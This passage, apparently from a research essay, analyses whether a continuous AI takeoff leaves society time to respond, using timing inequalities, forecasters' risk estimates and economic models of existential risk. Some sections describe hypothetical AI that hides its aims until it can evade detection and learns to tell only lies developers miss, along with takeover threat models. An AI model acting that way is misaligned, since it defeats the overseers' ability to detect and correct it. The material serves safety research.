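The experiments are small and artificial, and the remedies often lowered the rate of bad answers even when the cue was present. But a developer who saw only the standard results could believe the problem was gone. Shah's point about high stakes doesn't help much here, because people look harder only if they suspect there is something left to find. Researchers did look harder, though, and found the weakness the year after the original problem came to light. I think premise 3 therefore remains plausible for faults that people keep studying, as long as they have the time.

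### The timing inequality

Premise 4 comes down to an inequality. Let T be the time from the first recognisable warning until AI is capable of causing a catastrophe, and let L be the response lag. The fix is ready in time if

T > L

Suppose capability doubles every d months and AI becomes capable of catastrophe n doublings after the warning. Then T = n × d, so the condition is n × d > L.

In this invented example, the danger comes five doublings after the warning, when AI is 32 times as capable on the forecaster's scale. The table shows how much time is left with each of two response lags. The first two doubling times in the table are close to ones METR has measured on software tasks.

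| Doubling time | Time available | With a 12-month lag | With a 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 35 months | 23 months to spare | 11 months to spare |
| 3.6 months | 18 months | 6 months to spare | 6 months too late |
| 1 month | 5 months | 7 months too late | 19 months too late |

Progress is continuous in every row. With five doublings, the response is in time if each doubling takes more than 2.4 months for the shorter lag, or more than 4.8 months for the longer one.

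The number of doublings matters as much as their length. If people ignore every warning smaller than a Chernobyl-scale accident, and that accident comes one doubling before the catastrophe, they have only seven months to respond even at the slowest of these rates, which is shorter than either lag. So the size of the warning people need, which Shah disagrees about, could decide the outcome even if everyone agreed about takeoff speed.

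A mistaken fix also uses up time. If developers have 35 months, spend 12 on a remedy, and find out a year later that it treated only the symptom, they have 11 months left to develop another. That is one month too few if the second remedy takes as long as the first.

Doublings may also get shorter as AI takes over more of the research. If the first takes seven months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, five doublings take about 21 months instead of 35. Anyone who extrapolated from the first doubling would think a 24-month lag was safe, when it would be almost three months too long.

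The lag depends on the kind of protection. Carlsmith notes that a company can recall a product quickly. In computer security, Chan and colleagues think attacks and defences could both move at the speed of AI and keep pace with each other. Defence is harder in biology, because a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one patient at a time. The inequality should use the lag for the slowest protection that is necessary.

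The lag also includes the time taken to decide whether to act, and rivals may each decide against it even if they all believe the warning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which the winner takes nearly everything. It predicts that a limited disaster would do little by itself to slow the race, because a catastrophe hurts a developer just as much when a rival causes it.

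A warning can convince a company that a disaster would be worse than it thought without weakening its reason to race. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the company, losing is worth nothing, and whoever wins has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs the company 1,000. On average, winning is then worth 0 and losing is worth −100, a difference of 100. If a warning convinces the company that a disaster would cost 2,000, the two values fall to −100 and −200, but the difference is still 100, so the company has just as much reason to race. If the company thinks its own chance of causing a disaster is 5 percent and its rival's is 15 percent, the same warning gives it more reason to race, because the difference rises from 200 to 300.

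In the same model, a warning can work if it is severe enough to bring in new rules, such as liability for developers or an agreement to share the winnings. The prediction also depends on the winner taking nearly everything, which Shah doubts will happen in a gradual takeoff. A continuous takeoff may therefore shorten the response lag as well as provide the warning.

### Fixes that have to work on stronger systems

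AI keeps improving while people work on a fix. If the fix arrives 12 months after the warning and AI capability doubles every seven months, AI will be about three times as capable by then. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, AI will be ten times as capable. In both cases the fix is ready before the danger, but it has to work on systems that did not exist when people began to design it.

A critic of relying on such fixes imagined a self-driving car whose engineers had corrected its faults with 1,001 separate patches. The car behaves reasonably most of the time, but the patches hardly help with a different kind of AI. An industry could do a great deal of this work during a slow takeoff and still have little protection against AGI.

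Shah and colleagues answer that protection doesn't have to work on arbitrarily capable AI. If progress is continuous, developers can prepare for the capabilities that might plausibly arise over the next few increases in scale, test their methods as they go, and find out which assumptions no longer hold. The plan is sensible if the methods fail visibly and gradually. The shorter the doubling time, the more often developers would have to repeat the tests.

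### Four hard cases

Soon after Shah published his case in 2020, a commenter objected that continuous progress need not be slow. Dealing with problems as they arise works better in a continuous takeoff, the commenter argued, but probably not well enough if the takeoff is fast. Shah and colleagues accept this point in the DeepMind strategy, which explicitly does not rely on any limit to the speed of progress in calendar time. They warn that automated research could leave people "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react, so AI would have to do much of the safety work as well.

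Chan and colleagues start from estimates of how much AI software improves when more research effort goes into it. If those estimates still hold after AI has fully automated its own development, and nothing else slows it down, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A seven-month doubling would then take three weeks, and five doublings would take three and a half months. Small failures could still come first, and each system could still resemble the last, so premises 1 and 5 might hold. Premise 4 would fail unless people could respond within those three and a half months. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments have to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as the evidence comes in.

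A sudden jump followed by a long plateau can be safer than that, depending on where the jump ends. Suppose one release gains four of the five doublings, and a chip shortage then holds AI at that level for eight years. The system's failures are alarming but survivable, and even a slow legislature has time to respond. If the release gains six doublings instead, it passes the dangerous level. People have had no warning from weaker systems, nobody has tested protections on a similar system, and the eight years begin with a system that could already cause a catastrophe. The plateau then helps only if the system doesn't attempt to cause one, or attempts to and fails.

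An AI that hides its aims until it can succeed is a problem at any speed of takeoff. Stronger systems are better at predicting what people will notice, so Carlsmith expects fewer warnings as capabilities grow, whether or not the methods for making AI safe have improved. People could easily take the drop in warnings to mean that they had fixed the earlier problems, or that earlier systems' lack of intelligence had caused them. Some researchers also expect behaviour to change abruptly even if ability grows smoothly. An AI that can conceal only 95 percent of what it is doing has a reason to wait, because people would discover the rest, but it has a reason to act once it can conceal everything.

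Continuity supports Shah's expectation that people would first catch a weaker system deceiving them. But in a fast takeoff, systems that deceive clumsily might exist for only a few days, and developers who penalised the lies they caught might be left with an AI that told only the lies they missed. If nobody recognises a warning, T is zero however long the takeoff lasts.

In the last case, the danger is visible only inside a company. According to Chan and colleagues, companies use the AI systems that automate research internally first, so a great deal of automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. Existing reporting rules either do not cover this use adequately or do not specify what companies must report. Suppose a company's researchers see the first warning 18 months before the danger arrives, and the company keeps the system to itself for eight months. The government then has only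 ten months to respond, which is too little if it needs a year. The company may also miss some of the system's abilities. Shah and his co-authors value gradual public release partly because users are likely to discover abilities that the developer overlooked.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) criticises policies for assuming that people can identify, rank and counter new AI threats before they do harm. AI companies publish thresholds at which they consider a capability dangerous, but these differ substantially between companies, and nobody can reliably confirm that a system has crossed one. Governments therefore need to know well in advance who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise. That would help them respond faster after a warning, but it would not make the warning come earlier.

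### Who would do the research

In 2022 Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued that takeoff speed also determines who does most of the work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. In a fast takeoff, the risk of AI seizing control never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so most of the research would come from people who were already worried about catastrophe. In a slow takeoff, which he defined as one where AI is already a very big deal before AGI arrives, many parts of the problem appear earlier, in systems that cannot cause extinction. Companies then do a lot of the research for ordinary commercial reasons.

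Researchers worried about AI risk have to solve the whole problem themselves if takeoff is fast, but if it is slow, they should predict what the industry will neglect and work on that. Shlegeris had come to think that developers would use simple versions of several well-known safety proposals anyway, such as having one AI help people evaluate another's answers.

A commenter objected that companies have an incentive to train AI in ways that conceal its problems, because the systems with the fewest visible faults look the most successful. The danger might then be no more obvious in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. Shlegeris and the commenter both discussed Facebook's news feed, which had favoured whatever people clicked on. Shlegeris thought users' annoyance with it showed that people notice slightly misaligned systems. The commenter thought it showed only that a company corrects the faults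 its users can see, and that subtler ones would remain. This is another form of the surface-fix dispute, in which market incentives determine which faults get fixed.

Another objection was that research takes calendar time as well as workers. If the necessary research takes a year longer than the takeoff, it will come too late even if the takeoff is slow, and hiring more people may not speed it up much. Every developer with a supercomputer would also have to accept the results, which could be slow, since most scientists took decades to accept evolution and plate tectonics.

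Shlegeris's argument seems right for the faults that users and testers can see. Google DeepMind's 2025 strategy has thirty authors and looks like the industrial effort he expected. But its first author, Shah, was already working on AI safety before he joined the company, so it is hard to say how much of this work the industry would have done without people like him.

If Shlegeris is right, a fast takeoff would make endogenous safety effort nearly fixed, because the catastrophe would come before most of the people a warning might recruit had started work. A forecaster who expects a fast takeoff should mainly count the safety researchers already working when it begins.

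## How far the estimates move under fast or discontinuous takeoff

Few forecasters have said what their estimate would be if takeoff were fast. The clearest exception is Rohin Shah, who in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts put the overall risk at about 10 percent, but at about 70 percent if AI went from human level to 10,000 times that level within a week.

He trusted the 70 percent less than his other figures. He put it at "70% of doom or something, maybe more" and said he did not know what that world would look like, whereas he had at least a plausible story for the others. If AI could improve that abruptly, he said, many other things about the world would be strange too. The only way he mentioned that people might survive was if researchers had predicted the jump and taken care in advance. They would have had to rely on theory, since they could not have seen the danger in weaker systems.

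The 70 percent figure applies to a jump, not to every fast takeoff. Shah described the gradual alternative as AI twice as capable as a human, then three times, then four. He said he would also be "pretty worried" if AI stayed at twice human level for a few months and someone then deployed a system at 10,000 times human level. He gave no figure for that case or for a six-month takeoff without jumps.

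### Combining Shah's two figures

Shah did not say in the interview how likely he thought such a jump was, but his two figures limit the answer. Let q be the probability of a jump and g the risk of catastrophe without one. The overall risk is the average of the two cases, weighted by how likely each is:

0.10 = 0.70q + g(1 − q)

Shah did not do this calculation himself. Because g cannot be negative, q cannot exceed 0.10/0.70, or about 14 percent. Anyone who accepts both of his figures therefore has to give a jump at most that probability, and the maximum applies only if every other kind of takeoff is perfectly safe.

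Shah later suggested adding about 4 percentage points to his 5 percent estimate to allow for discontinuous takeoff. If such a takeoff carries a 70 percent risk, that increase implies that he gave it a lower probability, about 6 percent.

With q at 5 percent, g is about 7 percent. Suppose another forecaster agrees with Shah about the risk with and without a jump, but thinks a jump is more likely. Her overall risk estimate is about 26 percent if she gives a jump a 30 percent chance, and about 38 percent if she gives it a 50 percent chance. The table repeats the calculation for other values that Shah might have had in mind.

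| Shah's chance of a jump | Risk without a jump | Overall risk if a jump has a 30 percent chance | Overall risk if a jump has a 50 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9.4 percent | 28 percent | 40 percent |
| 5 percent | 6.8 percent | 26 percent | 38 percent |
| 10 percent | 3.3 percent | 23 percent | 37 percent |

The overall risk changes little from row to row. It depends more on the 70 percent risk assigned to a jump, the figure Shah trusted least. If that figure were 50 percent, the overall risk in the middle row would fall from 26 percent to 21, and if it were 90 percent, the overall risk would rise to 31.

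Shah may instead have left jumps out of his 10 percent, since he later talked about adding to an estimate to account for them. In that case g is 10 percent and the limit of one in seven no longer applies. The overall risk is then 13 percent if the chance of a jump is 5 percent, 28 percent if it is 30 percent, and 40 percent if it is 50 percent. On either reading, a forecaster who agrees with Shah on everything except the likelihood of a jump could end up with three or four times his estimate.

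The same arithmetic limits how much risk an optimist can assign to a fast but smooth takeoff. Suppose she puts the overall risk at 10 percent, and gives a 5 percent chance to a jump and a 30 percent chance to a smooth takeoff lasting less than a year. If the risk from a jump is 70 percent, jumps account for 3.5 of her 10 points. Even if slower takeoffs carried no risk, the remaining 6.5 points would allow a risk of at most 22 percent in the fast, smooth case. She therefore needs a reason to think people would usually cope with a takeoff of a few months, even though many fixes would not be ready in time.

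### How likely people think a fast takeoff is

In a 2021 online exchange about his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects an abrupt takeoff, Paul Christiano gave about 30 percent to a fast takeoff by his own test, which is based on how quickly world output doubles. He gave perhaps 10 to 20 percent to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagines. When a critic questioned his confidence that progress would be smooth, Christiano replied that he gave similar probabilities to several other strange possibilities, including one in which growth never accelerates dramatically. There were so many of these possibilities that he was not sure he could avoid giving many of them figures that low. The 10 to 20 percent therefore partly reflects how many strange futures he was considering, and not only the evidence against a jump.

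Christiano added that he was predicting fairly continuous improvement in AI's performance, "not that AI isn't risky or even that risk will emerge gradually". A forecaster who counts on endogenous effort must also assume that the danger will emerge gradually, which his prediction doesn't cover.

Eli Lifland, who helped build the AI Futures Model, measures takeoff from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. He defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. In December 2025, as the AI Futures Project reported, he gave a 30 percent chance that this takeoff would take less than a year and a 60 percent chance of less than three. The model alone gave 26 and 43 percent. Lifland raised both figures mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the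 wider economy, and because companies with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs less computing power.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gave a median of two years for the same takeoff and a 20 percent chance that it would last longer than about ten years. He said slower takeoffs felt less pressing to him partly because people can do something about them later. This applies the reasoning behind endogenous effort to the choice of what to work on now.

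The gap between two median dates can give the wrong impression of how long a takeoff will last. Lifland's median dates for an Automated Coder and for a top-expert-dominating AI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. The numbers differ because the wait for an Automated Coder and the takeoff after it each have some chance of being very long. For example, suppose an Automated Coder is equally likely to arrive in 2030, 2032 or 2050, and the takeoff after it lasts one year with probability two thirds and ten years otherwise. The median dates for the start and end of takeoff are then 2032 and 2040, eight years apart, although the median takeoff lasts one year.

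In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its model to include the training that developers must do before a software improvement takes effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. One of its forecasters also made a quarter of the simulated takeoffs last at least six months, to allow for bottlenecks the model might miss. The group now says its forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without government action to slow it. This assumption makes them awkward to combine with a forecast that depends on society's response, because one response could be to slow AI down.

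In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates how soon three milestones would follow AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25 percent chance that AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields would arrive within one year. He gives the same chance that in less than two years AI could achieve a century's technological progress in a year, if it had its own laboratories and factories. He also gives a 25 percent chance of reaching a point of no return in less than three years, after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. His median estimates for the three milestones are four, ten and ten years.

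The gap before the point of no return roughly measures how long people have to respond, which is what anyone who expects endogenous safety effort needs to know. Alexander describes his numbers for this gap as a hand-waving combination of his other estimates.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | How quickly | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | World output doubles | Within one year, before any four-year doubling | About 30 percent |
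| Lifland | Automated Coder to superintelligence | Under one year | 30 percent |
| Lifland | Automated Coder to superintelligence | Under three years | 60 percent |
| Alexander | AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge jobs to AI beyond the top geniuses in 90 percent of fields | Under one year | 25 percent |
| Alexander | AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge jobs to the point of no return | Under three years | 25 percent |

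None of these probabilities can be used as q in the equation. Shah's 70 percent is for a jump within a week, while Lifland's 30 percent covers takeoffs of up to a year, including smooth ones. Combining the two gives the 26 percent calculated above, but that figure describes neither man's view, because Shah never said how dangerous most of Lifland's fast takeoffs would be. Christiano's 10 to 20 percent is probably the nearest match to Shah's jump, though neither defined his scenario precisely enough to be sure.

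### What surveys have asked

No published survey or forecasting tournament appears to have asked directly for the risk of catastrophe at different takeoff speeds. The closest ones address only part of the question. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records). One question asked how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. The answers bear on how likely a fast takeoff is. The pilot also asked about effects on society, but those questions were conditional on the results of hypothetical AI evaluations, not on takeoff speed.

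The institute has asked similar questions in its larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round about whether AI's contribution to AI research will set off an explosion in capabilities. A later round, in May and June 2026, covered major harms from AI and is the nearest thing to the missing survey. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), many of the questions specified how far AI would progress, which let the institute partly isolate the extra risk from rapid near-term progress.

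Progress by a certain date is different from takeoff speed, however. AI could reach a very high level by 2030 through steady improvement, or be unimpressive in 2030 and make a sudden jump in 2031. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) found another problem with an earlier round. Panellists had to predict what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The institute then reported the predicted share as the probability of each scenario. A panellist who was certain progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would therefore appear to give rapid progress a 20 percent chance.

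Another survey asked researchers how likely each of five scenarios was, given that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. Calculating the risk in a fast takeoff from such an answer also requires the researcher's estimates of the overall risk and of the chance of a fast takeoff. Suppose she thinks that a fifth of AI catastrophes would follow a fast takeoff, and that the overall risk is 10 percent. Fast takeoff then contributes 2 percentage points of that risk. If she gives fast takeoff a 5 percent chance, her risk in that case is 2/5, or 40 percent, but if she gives it a 20 percent chance, the risk is only 10 percent.

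There is slightly more evidence about timelines. In a February 2026 survey of 59 people prominent in work on existential risk, those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of extinction or permanent disempowerment. The correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in risk estimates. It also doesn't show how those estimates depend on what happens after AGI arrives.

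A survey may answer the missing question of how the chance of successful alignment changes with the number of years available for the work. A supporter of deliberately slowing takeoff has said that colleagues are trying to put this question to respected researchers. He expects the chance to be substantially higher with several extra years or decades than with none.

### Estimates that depend on how society responds

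Some forecasters have conditioned on society's response instead of on speed. One forecast, posted on a forum before 2025, put the overall risk of existential catastrophe from AI at about 50 percent and then divided up the ways to avoid it:

- 10 points for worlds where alignment is not very hard and common-sense efforts are enough
- 20 points for worlds where hard technical work succeeds without much help from governance, probably with weaker AI systems helping to align stronger ones
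- 20 points for worlds where technical work succeeds because governments and companies slow down, leaving plenty of time with systems that are useful to study but cannot yet cause a catastrophe

The forecast gives no figure for fast takeoff, but its estimates imply upper limits on the risk. If takeoff were too fast for anyone to coordinate a slowdown, the last 20-point reduction in risk would be in doubt, and the risk could rise to 70 percent. A sudden jump might also remove the weaker systems that were expected to help, putting another 20 points in doubt and raising the possible risk to 90 percent. The actual risk could be lower, because in some of these cases efforts might still succeed another way.

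The same forecaster did estimate how timelines affect the risk, putting it at 65 percent if AGI arrived before 2025 and lowering it in steps to 45 percent if AGI arrived after 2060. On these figures, several extra decades before AGI would lower the risk by about as much as the slowdown does.

In 2023, Christiano estimated a 22 percent chance of AI taking over. Of this, 15 points came from AI systems that humans build, and the rest from later systems that AI itself builds. When a commenter asked about the effect of society's response, he said the 15 percent would be more like 50 percent if nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover. If people continued to make no effort indefinitely, he thought the risk might be 80 to 90 percent. He added that "no effort" did not seem a fully coherent condition, and that it is hard to distinguish voluntary measures from government regulation.

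The commenter's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe was above 95 percent without a "societal shift" or effective intervention. This can't be compared directly with Christiano's 50 percent, because the two estimates have different conditions. The commenter later explained that the 95 percent assumed people would try various measures and that these would prove insufficient, which makes catastrophe nearly certain by definition, barring good luck. Most of the uncertainty is then about whether the response will be sufficient. The commenter was reluctant to put a number on that, but was less hopeful after seeing how the world responded to Covid.

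Alexander's estimates come closer to separating out the safety effort companies would make anyway. He gives a 50 percent chance that the first AI systems to pass the point of no return would want to eliminate humanity if companies did only as much safety work as normal commercial incentives encourage, and a 20 percent chance if they did as much as they do now. Commercial incentives might strengthen as accidents become more costly, but Alexander gives only a 50 percent chance that, before the point of no return, an AI disaster or near-disaster will frighten people as much as the September 11 attacks or the start of the Covid pandemic did. His median estimate of the time from AGI to that point is ten years, so he does not expect even a fairly long takeoff to guarantee such a warning.

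*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives the widest range of estimates. It describes five levels of effort that society and AI companies might make. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under the most ambitious plan and 75 percent under the least ambitious, which involves almost no dedicated safety effort. Under a plan between these two, a small team inside a company works with a limited share of its computing power.

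These estimates offer a rough check on claims about takeoff speed. If a fast takeoff is more dangerous only because people have less time to respond, it should be no more dangerous than a slow takeoff in which nobody responds. On Christiano's estimates, that would limit the risk from AI systems built by humans to about 50 percent, or to 80 or 90 percent if such systems stayed in use indefinitely in the slow takeoff. A forecaster who gives a higher risk for fast takeoff than for slow takeoff with no response must believe that something besides the shorter time makes fast takeoff more dangerous.

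### Why the difference is not all due to speed

Shah remarks that a world with a sudden jump would be strange in many ways. If we learned that takeoff will be fast, we would also learn something about how AI works, who controls it and how hard it is to align. The 60-point difference between his two figures includes the effects of all these things, as well as takeoff speed.

His disagreements with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group where Yudkowsky works, show how closely these beliefs are linked. Compared with MIRI, he thinks slow takeoff is much more likely, puts less faith in precise mathematical theories of intelligence, and is more confident that researchers will fix problems as they arise. He also doubts that a powerful AI will single-mindedly pursue one goal. A forecaster who gives a jump a 50 percent chance probably disagrees with him on several of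 these points, so she may not accept his estimate of a 7 percent risk without a jump either. If she put that risk at 20 percent, her overall estimate would be 45 percent instead of 38 percent.

An invented example shows how large the confusion can be. Suppose alignment is hard in 20 percent of possible worlds and easier in the rest. Takeoff is fast in half of the hard worlds but only a tenth of the easier ones, perhaps because the same unexpected discovery makes AI improve quickly and makes it difficult to understand. The risks are as follows:

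| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Easier alignment | 4 percent | 20 percent |
| Hard alignment | 40 percent | 80 percent |

A forecaster who learns that takeoff is fast should conclude that alignment is probably hard, since alignment is hard in 56 percent of fast-takeoff worlds. Her risk estimate is then 53 percent, compared with 8 percent if she learns that takeoff is slow. Speed itself causes less than half of this 45-point difference. The average risk would be 32 percent if takeoff were fast in all of these worlds and 11 percent if it were slow in all of them, a difference of 21 points.

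The other differences might instead make a fast takeoff look safer than speed alone would. In the AI Futures Model, the fastest takeoffs usually happen when AI's judgment about which research to pursue improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. AI with that judgment might also be unusually useful for safety research. Lifland told AXRP that, especially in a fast takeoff, one or a few governments or companies might make a choice that determines everything afterwards. That could be disastrous if the leader were reckless, but a careful leader far ahead of its rivals would have less reason to race.

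Takeoff speed may also be related to timelines, though forecasters disagree about how. In the AI Futures Model, an earlier Automated Coder tends to mean a faster takeoff, so fast takeoffs tend to come after fewer years of preparation. Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, doubts this link and suspects that a later start could produce an extremely fast takeoff, because so much computing power would have accumulated by then. In that case, society would have longer to prepare but very little time to react once takeoff began.

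Alexander faces the same problem in estimating the effect of a pause. He gives a 40 percent chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. If a pause removed all the danger, his 20 percent risk would fall to 12 percent. He keeps his estimate at about 20 percent, partly because he thinks a pause would mostly postpone the danger. He also thinks a pause is more likely in worlds that are already safer, where progress is slower and there are more warnings. Comparing worlds with a pause to worlds without one would therefore overstate how much the pause itself reduces the risk.

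The relevant number depends on the decision. In the invented example, someone who learns that takeoff will be fast should prepare for a risk of 53 percent. A government deciding whether to slow AI down should expect to reduce the risk by closer to 21 percentage points than to 45, because a slower takeoff would not make a hard alignment problem easy. Shah's 70 percent, like the 53 percent, is an estimate of the risk given a fast takeoff. He has not said how much slowing that takeoff would reduce the risk.

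## Economic models in which society buys more safety as risk grows

In a model, economists can separate the effect of speed from other differences between fast and slow worlds. They specify how danger depends on technology, change only the rate of progress, and recalculate the risk. In one such model, safety effort responds to risk, as it does in Shah's forecast, but faster progress usually lowers the risk.

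Leopold Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drafted the first version. He suggested that humanity may be living in a "time of perils", with technology powerful enough to destroy it but not enough wealth to make people willing to spend much on safety. The economist Philip Trammell later joined him. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, use these variables:

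- A is the level of technology, measured by the most that society could consume in a year.
- x is the share of A that people actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky products or paying for pandemic detection.
- C = A × x is consumption.

The hazard rate, h, depends on both technology and safety:

h = k × A^α × x^β

The constant k sets the overall level of the hazard. Because α is positive, better technology raises the hazard if people keep consuming the same share of what they could. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, so society can lower the hazard without consuming less if it spends all further growth on safety. In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling A then doubles the hazard, while halving x cuts it to a quarter. Doing both halves the hazard and leaves consumption unchanged.

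At every moment, a single planner decides how much consumption to give up to reduce the chance of losing the whole future. While people are poor, they value extra consumption highly and have less to lose, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. At some point the planner starts to give up consumption for safety, and the hazard begins to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists have described for pollution.

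Catastrophe is eventually certain unless the hazard falls quickly enough for its total over all future years to be finite. In the model, it falls that quickly only if doubling people's consumption more than halves the value they place on a little extra consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the evidence supports this condition.

The simulation starts in about 1949 and puts today's hazard at 0.1 percent a year. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Technology grows by 2 percent a year throughout. In the long run, consumption grows by only 0.8 percent a year because the rest goes to safety, and the hazard falls by 0.4 percent a year. At that rate, the hazard takes more than 170 years to halve, so the simulation covers a far longer period than any AI takeoff.

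### Why faster growth can lower total risk

Technology passes through each level only once, so one can find the cumulative hazard H by adding up the danger level by level instead of month by month. The time spent at each level is inversely proportional to the speed of progress there, v, which gives

H = ∫ h(A) / v(A) dA

Suppose society takes 50 years to cross a range of technology with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, which adds 0.05 to H. If progress is twice as fast, the crossing takes 25 years and adds only 0.025. Faster growth does not make people less safe in this model, because they leave each dangerous level of technology sooner, but they may think it does if they see the hazard rate rise faster than before during the crossing.

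Faster growth also brings an earlier shift to safety, because the planner spends more on safety as society gets richer. A planner who expects faster growth has more to lose, so they may spend more on safety even before the growth arrives.

In the simulation, a sudden leap to the technology of ten years from now raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. Stopping progress forever is much worse, because a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year gives an even chance of catastrophe within about 700 years and makes one certain eventually.

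Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat a jump in technology as the extreme case of acceleration. In their model, society avoids all the danger of the levels it skips because it spends no time at them. But Shah considers a jump the most dangerous case, because nobody would have learned from the systems in between.

### State risk and step risk

The formula for H above includes only state risk, the danger of having a technology, and leaves out step risk, the danger of developing it. Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in 2014, and Gan (2026) applies it to AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. State risk accumulates because each further month in use gives a system more chances to act against its developers' intentions, while step risk arises because nobody yet knows the properties of a stronger system when it is being trained. If developers make the same gains over more months, they face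 more state risk but the same step risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call step risk "transition risk" and add it to the model by letting the hazard depend on the speed of progress:

h = k × A^α × v^ζ × x^β

The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard responds to speed. If x does not change, doubling the speed multiplies the cumulative hazard by 2^(ζ − 1). If the planner adjusts x at once, the cumulative hazard rises less or falls. The table uses the simulation's values at technology levels where the planner is already spending on safety. It ignores any change in how much the planner values the future.

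| Type of risk | H at double speed, with x unchanged | H at double speed, with an immediate response |
|---|---|---|
| State risk only (ζ = 0) | 50 percent of its old value | 50 percent |
| Step risk, where each step is equally dangerous at any speed (ζ = 1) | 100 percent | 57 percent |
| Step risk, where steps are more dangerous close together (ζ = 2) | 200 percent | 66 percent |

Ordinary step risk therefore removes the benefit of speed without making speed harmful. The economist Charles Jones has modelled AI risk this way, as a game of Russian roulette in which the danger depends on how many times people pull the trigger rather than how fast. A permanent halt would still reduce the risk, because people would never take the later steps.

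Speed becomes harmful when steps are more dangerous when taken close together. That is plausible for AI if each new system arrives before researchers have understood the last one. Even then, an immediate response can cut risk by a third where it would otherwise have doubled (see table). With these values, acceleration would raise the risk after safety spending had begun only if ζ exceeded 5.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this effect. It assumes that one sacrifice can protect against several dangers at once. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses, for example, protects against mistakes at every laboratory. But if ten laboratories each need their own safety equipment, running the laboratories at the same time doesn't make the equipment cheaper.

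When both kinds of risk are present, there may be a safest speed. Suppose that crossing a dangerous range of technology in T years adds 0.001 × T to H from state risk and 0.4 / T from step risk. The total is lowest at 20 years, when it is 0.04, and rises to 0.05 at either 10 or 40 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revised *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is usually above zero and "may easily be high". Up to that rate, faster growth can also lower risk.

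### What changes when the response lags

This model assumes a much better response to danger than Shah's argument requires. The planner knows the hazard function, so it can act before any failure occurs. Spending improves safety immediately, without years of research. In their calculations of sudden changes in technology, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let policy "adjust instantaneously". With no response lag, the timing problem that makes a fast takeoff dangerous in Shah's argument can't arise.

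Aschenbrenner's 2019 model made a less optimistic assumption about safety. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), safety technology had to be invented in that model, and inventors could choose to work on ordinary technology instead. The model could still favour acceleration, because getting rich sooner meant fewer years of risk before people put serious effort into safety.

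Trammell and Aschenbrenner show with an example that the result can reverse if safety improves on its own schedule. The hazard is A × x, where A is the level of technology. After t years, technology has grown as (1 + t)^k, and x has fallen as (1 + t)^−2 regardless of technology. The cumulative hazard is then 1 / (1 − k) when k is below 1. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is 14 percent if k is 0.5, below 1 percent if k is 0.8, and zero if k is 1 or more.

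Most real responses fall between this fixed schedule and an instant reaction. The 2024 model has no lag, but adding one is straightforward. Suppose the planner always chooses the x that would have been right L years earlier, while technology grows at rate g. Over that time technology grows by a factor of exp(gL). In the long run of the simulation, x should fall by about 0.6 percent for each 1 percent rise in A, so the lagging planner's x is too high by a factor of exp(0.6gL). The hazard depends on the square of x and is therefore too high by exp(1.2gL). Society still spends time at each level in proportion to 1/g, which means that

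H is proportional to exp(1.2gL) / g

The 1/g term reflects the benefit of leaving each dangerous level sooner, and the exponential term reflects the harm from technology advancing faster than the planner responds. The table sets H to 100 for the case in which technology grows 20 percent during the lag period and the planner responds at once.

| Growth in technology over the lag period | H with no lag | H with the lag |
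|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 100 | 124 |
| 2.3 times | 22 | 59 |
| 10 times | 8 | 125 |
| 100 times | 4 | 994 |

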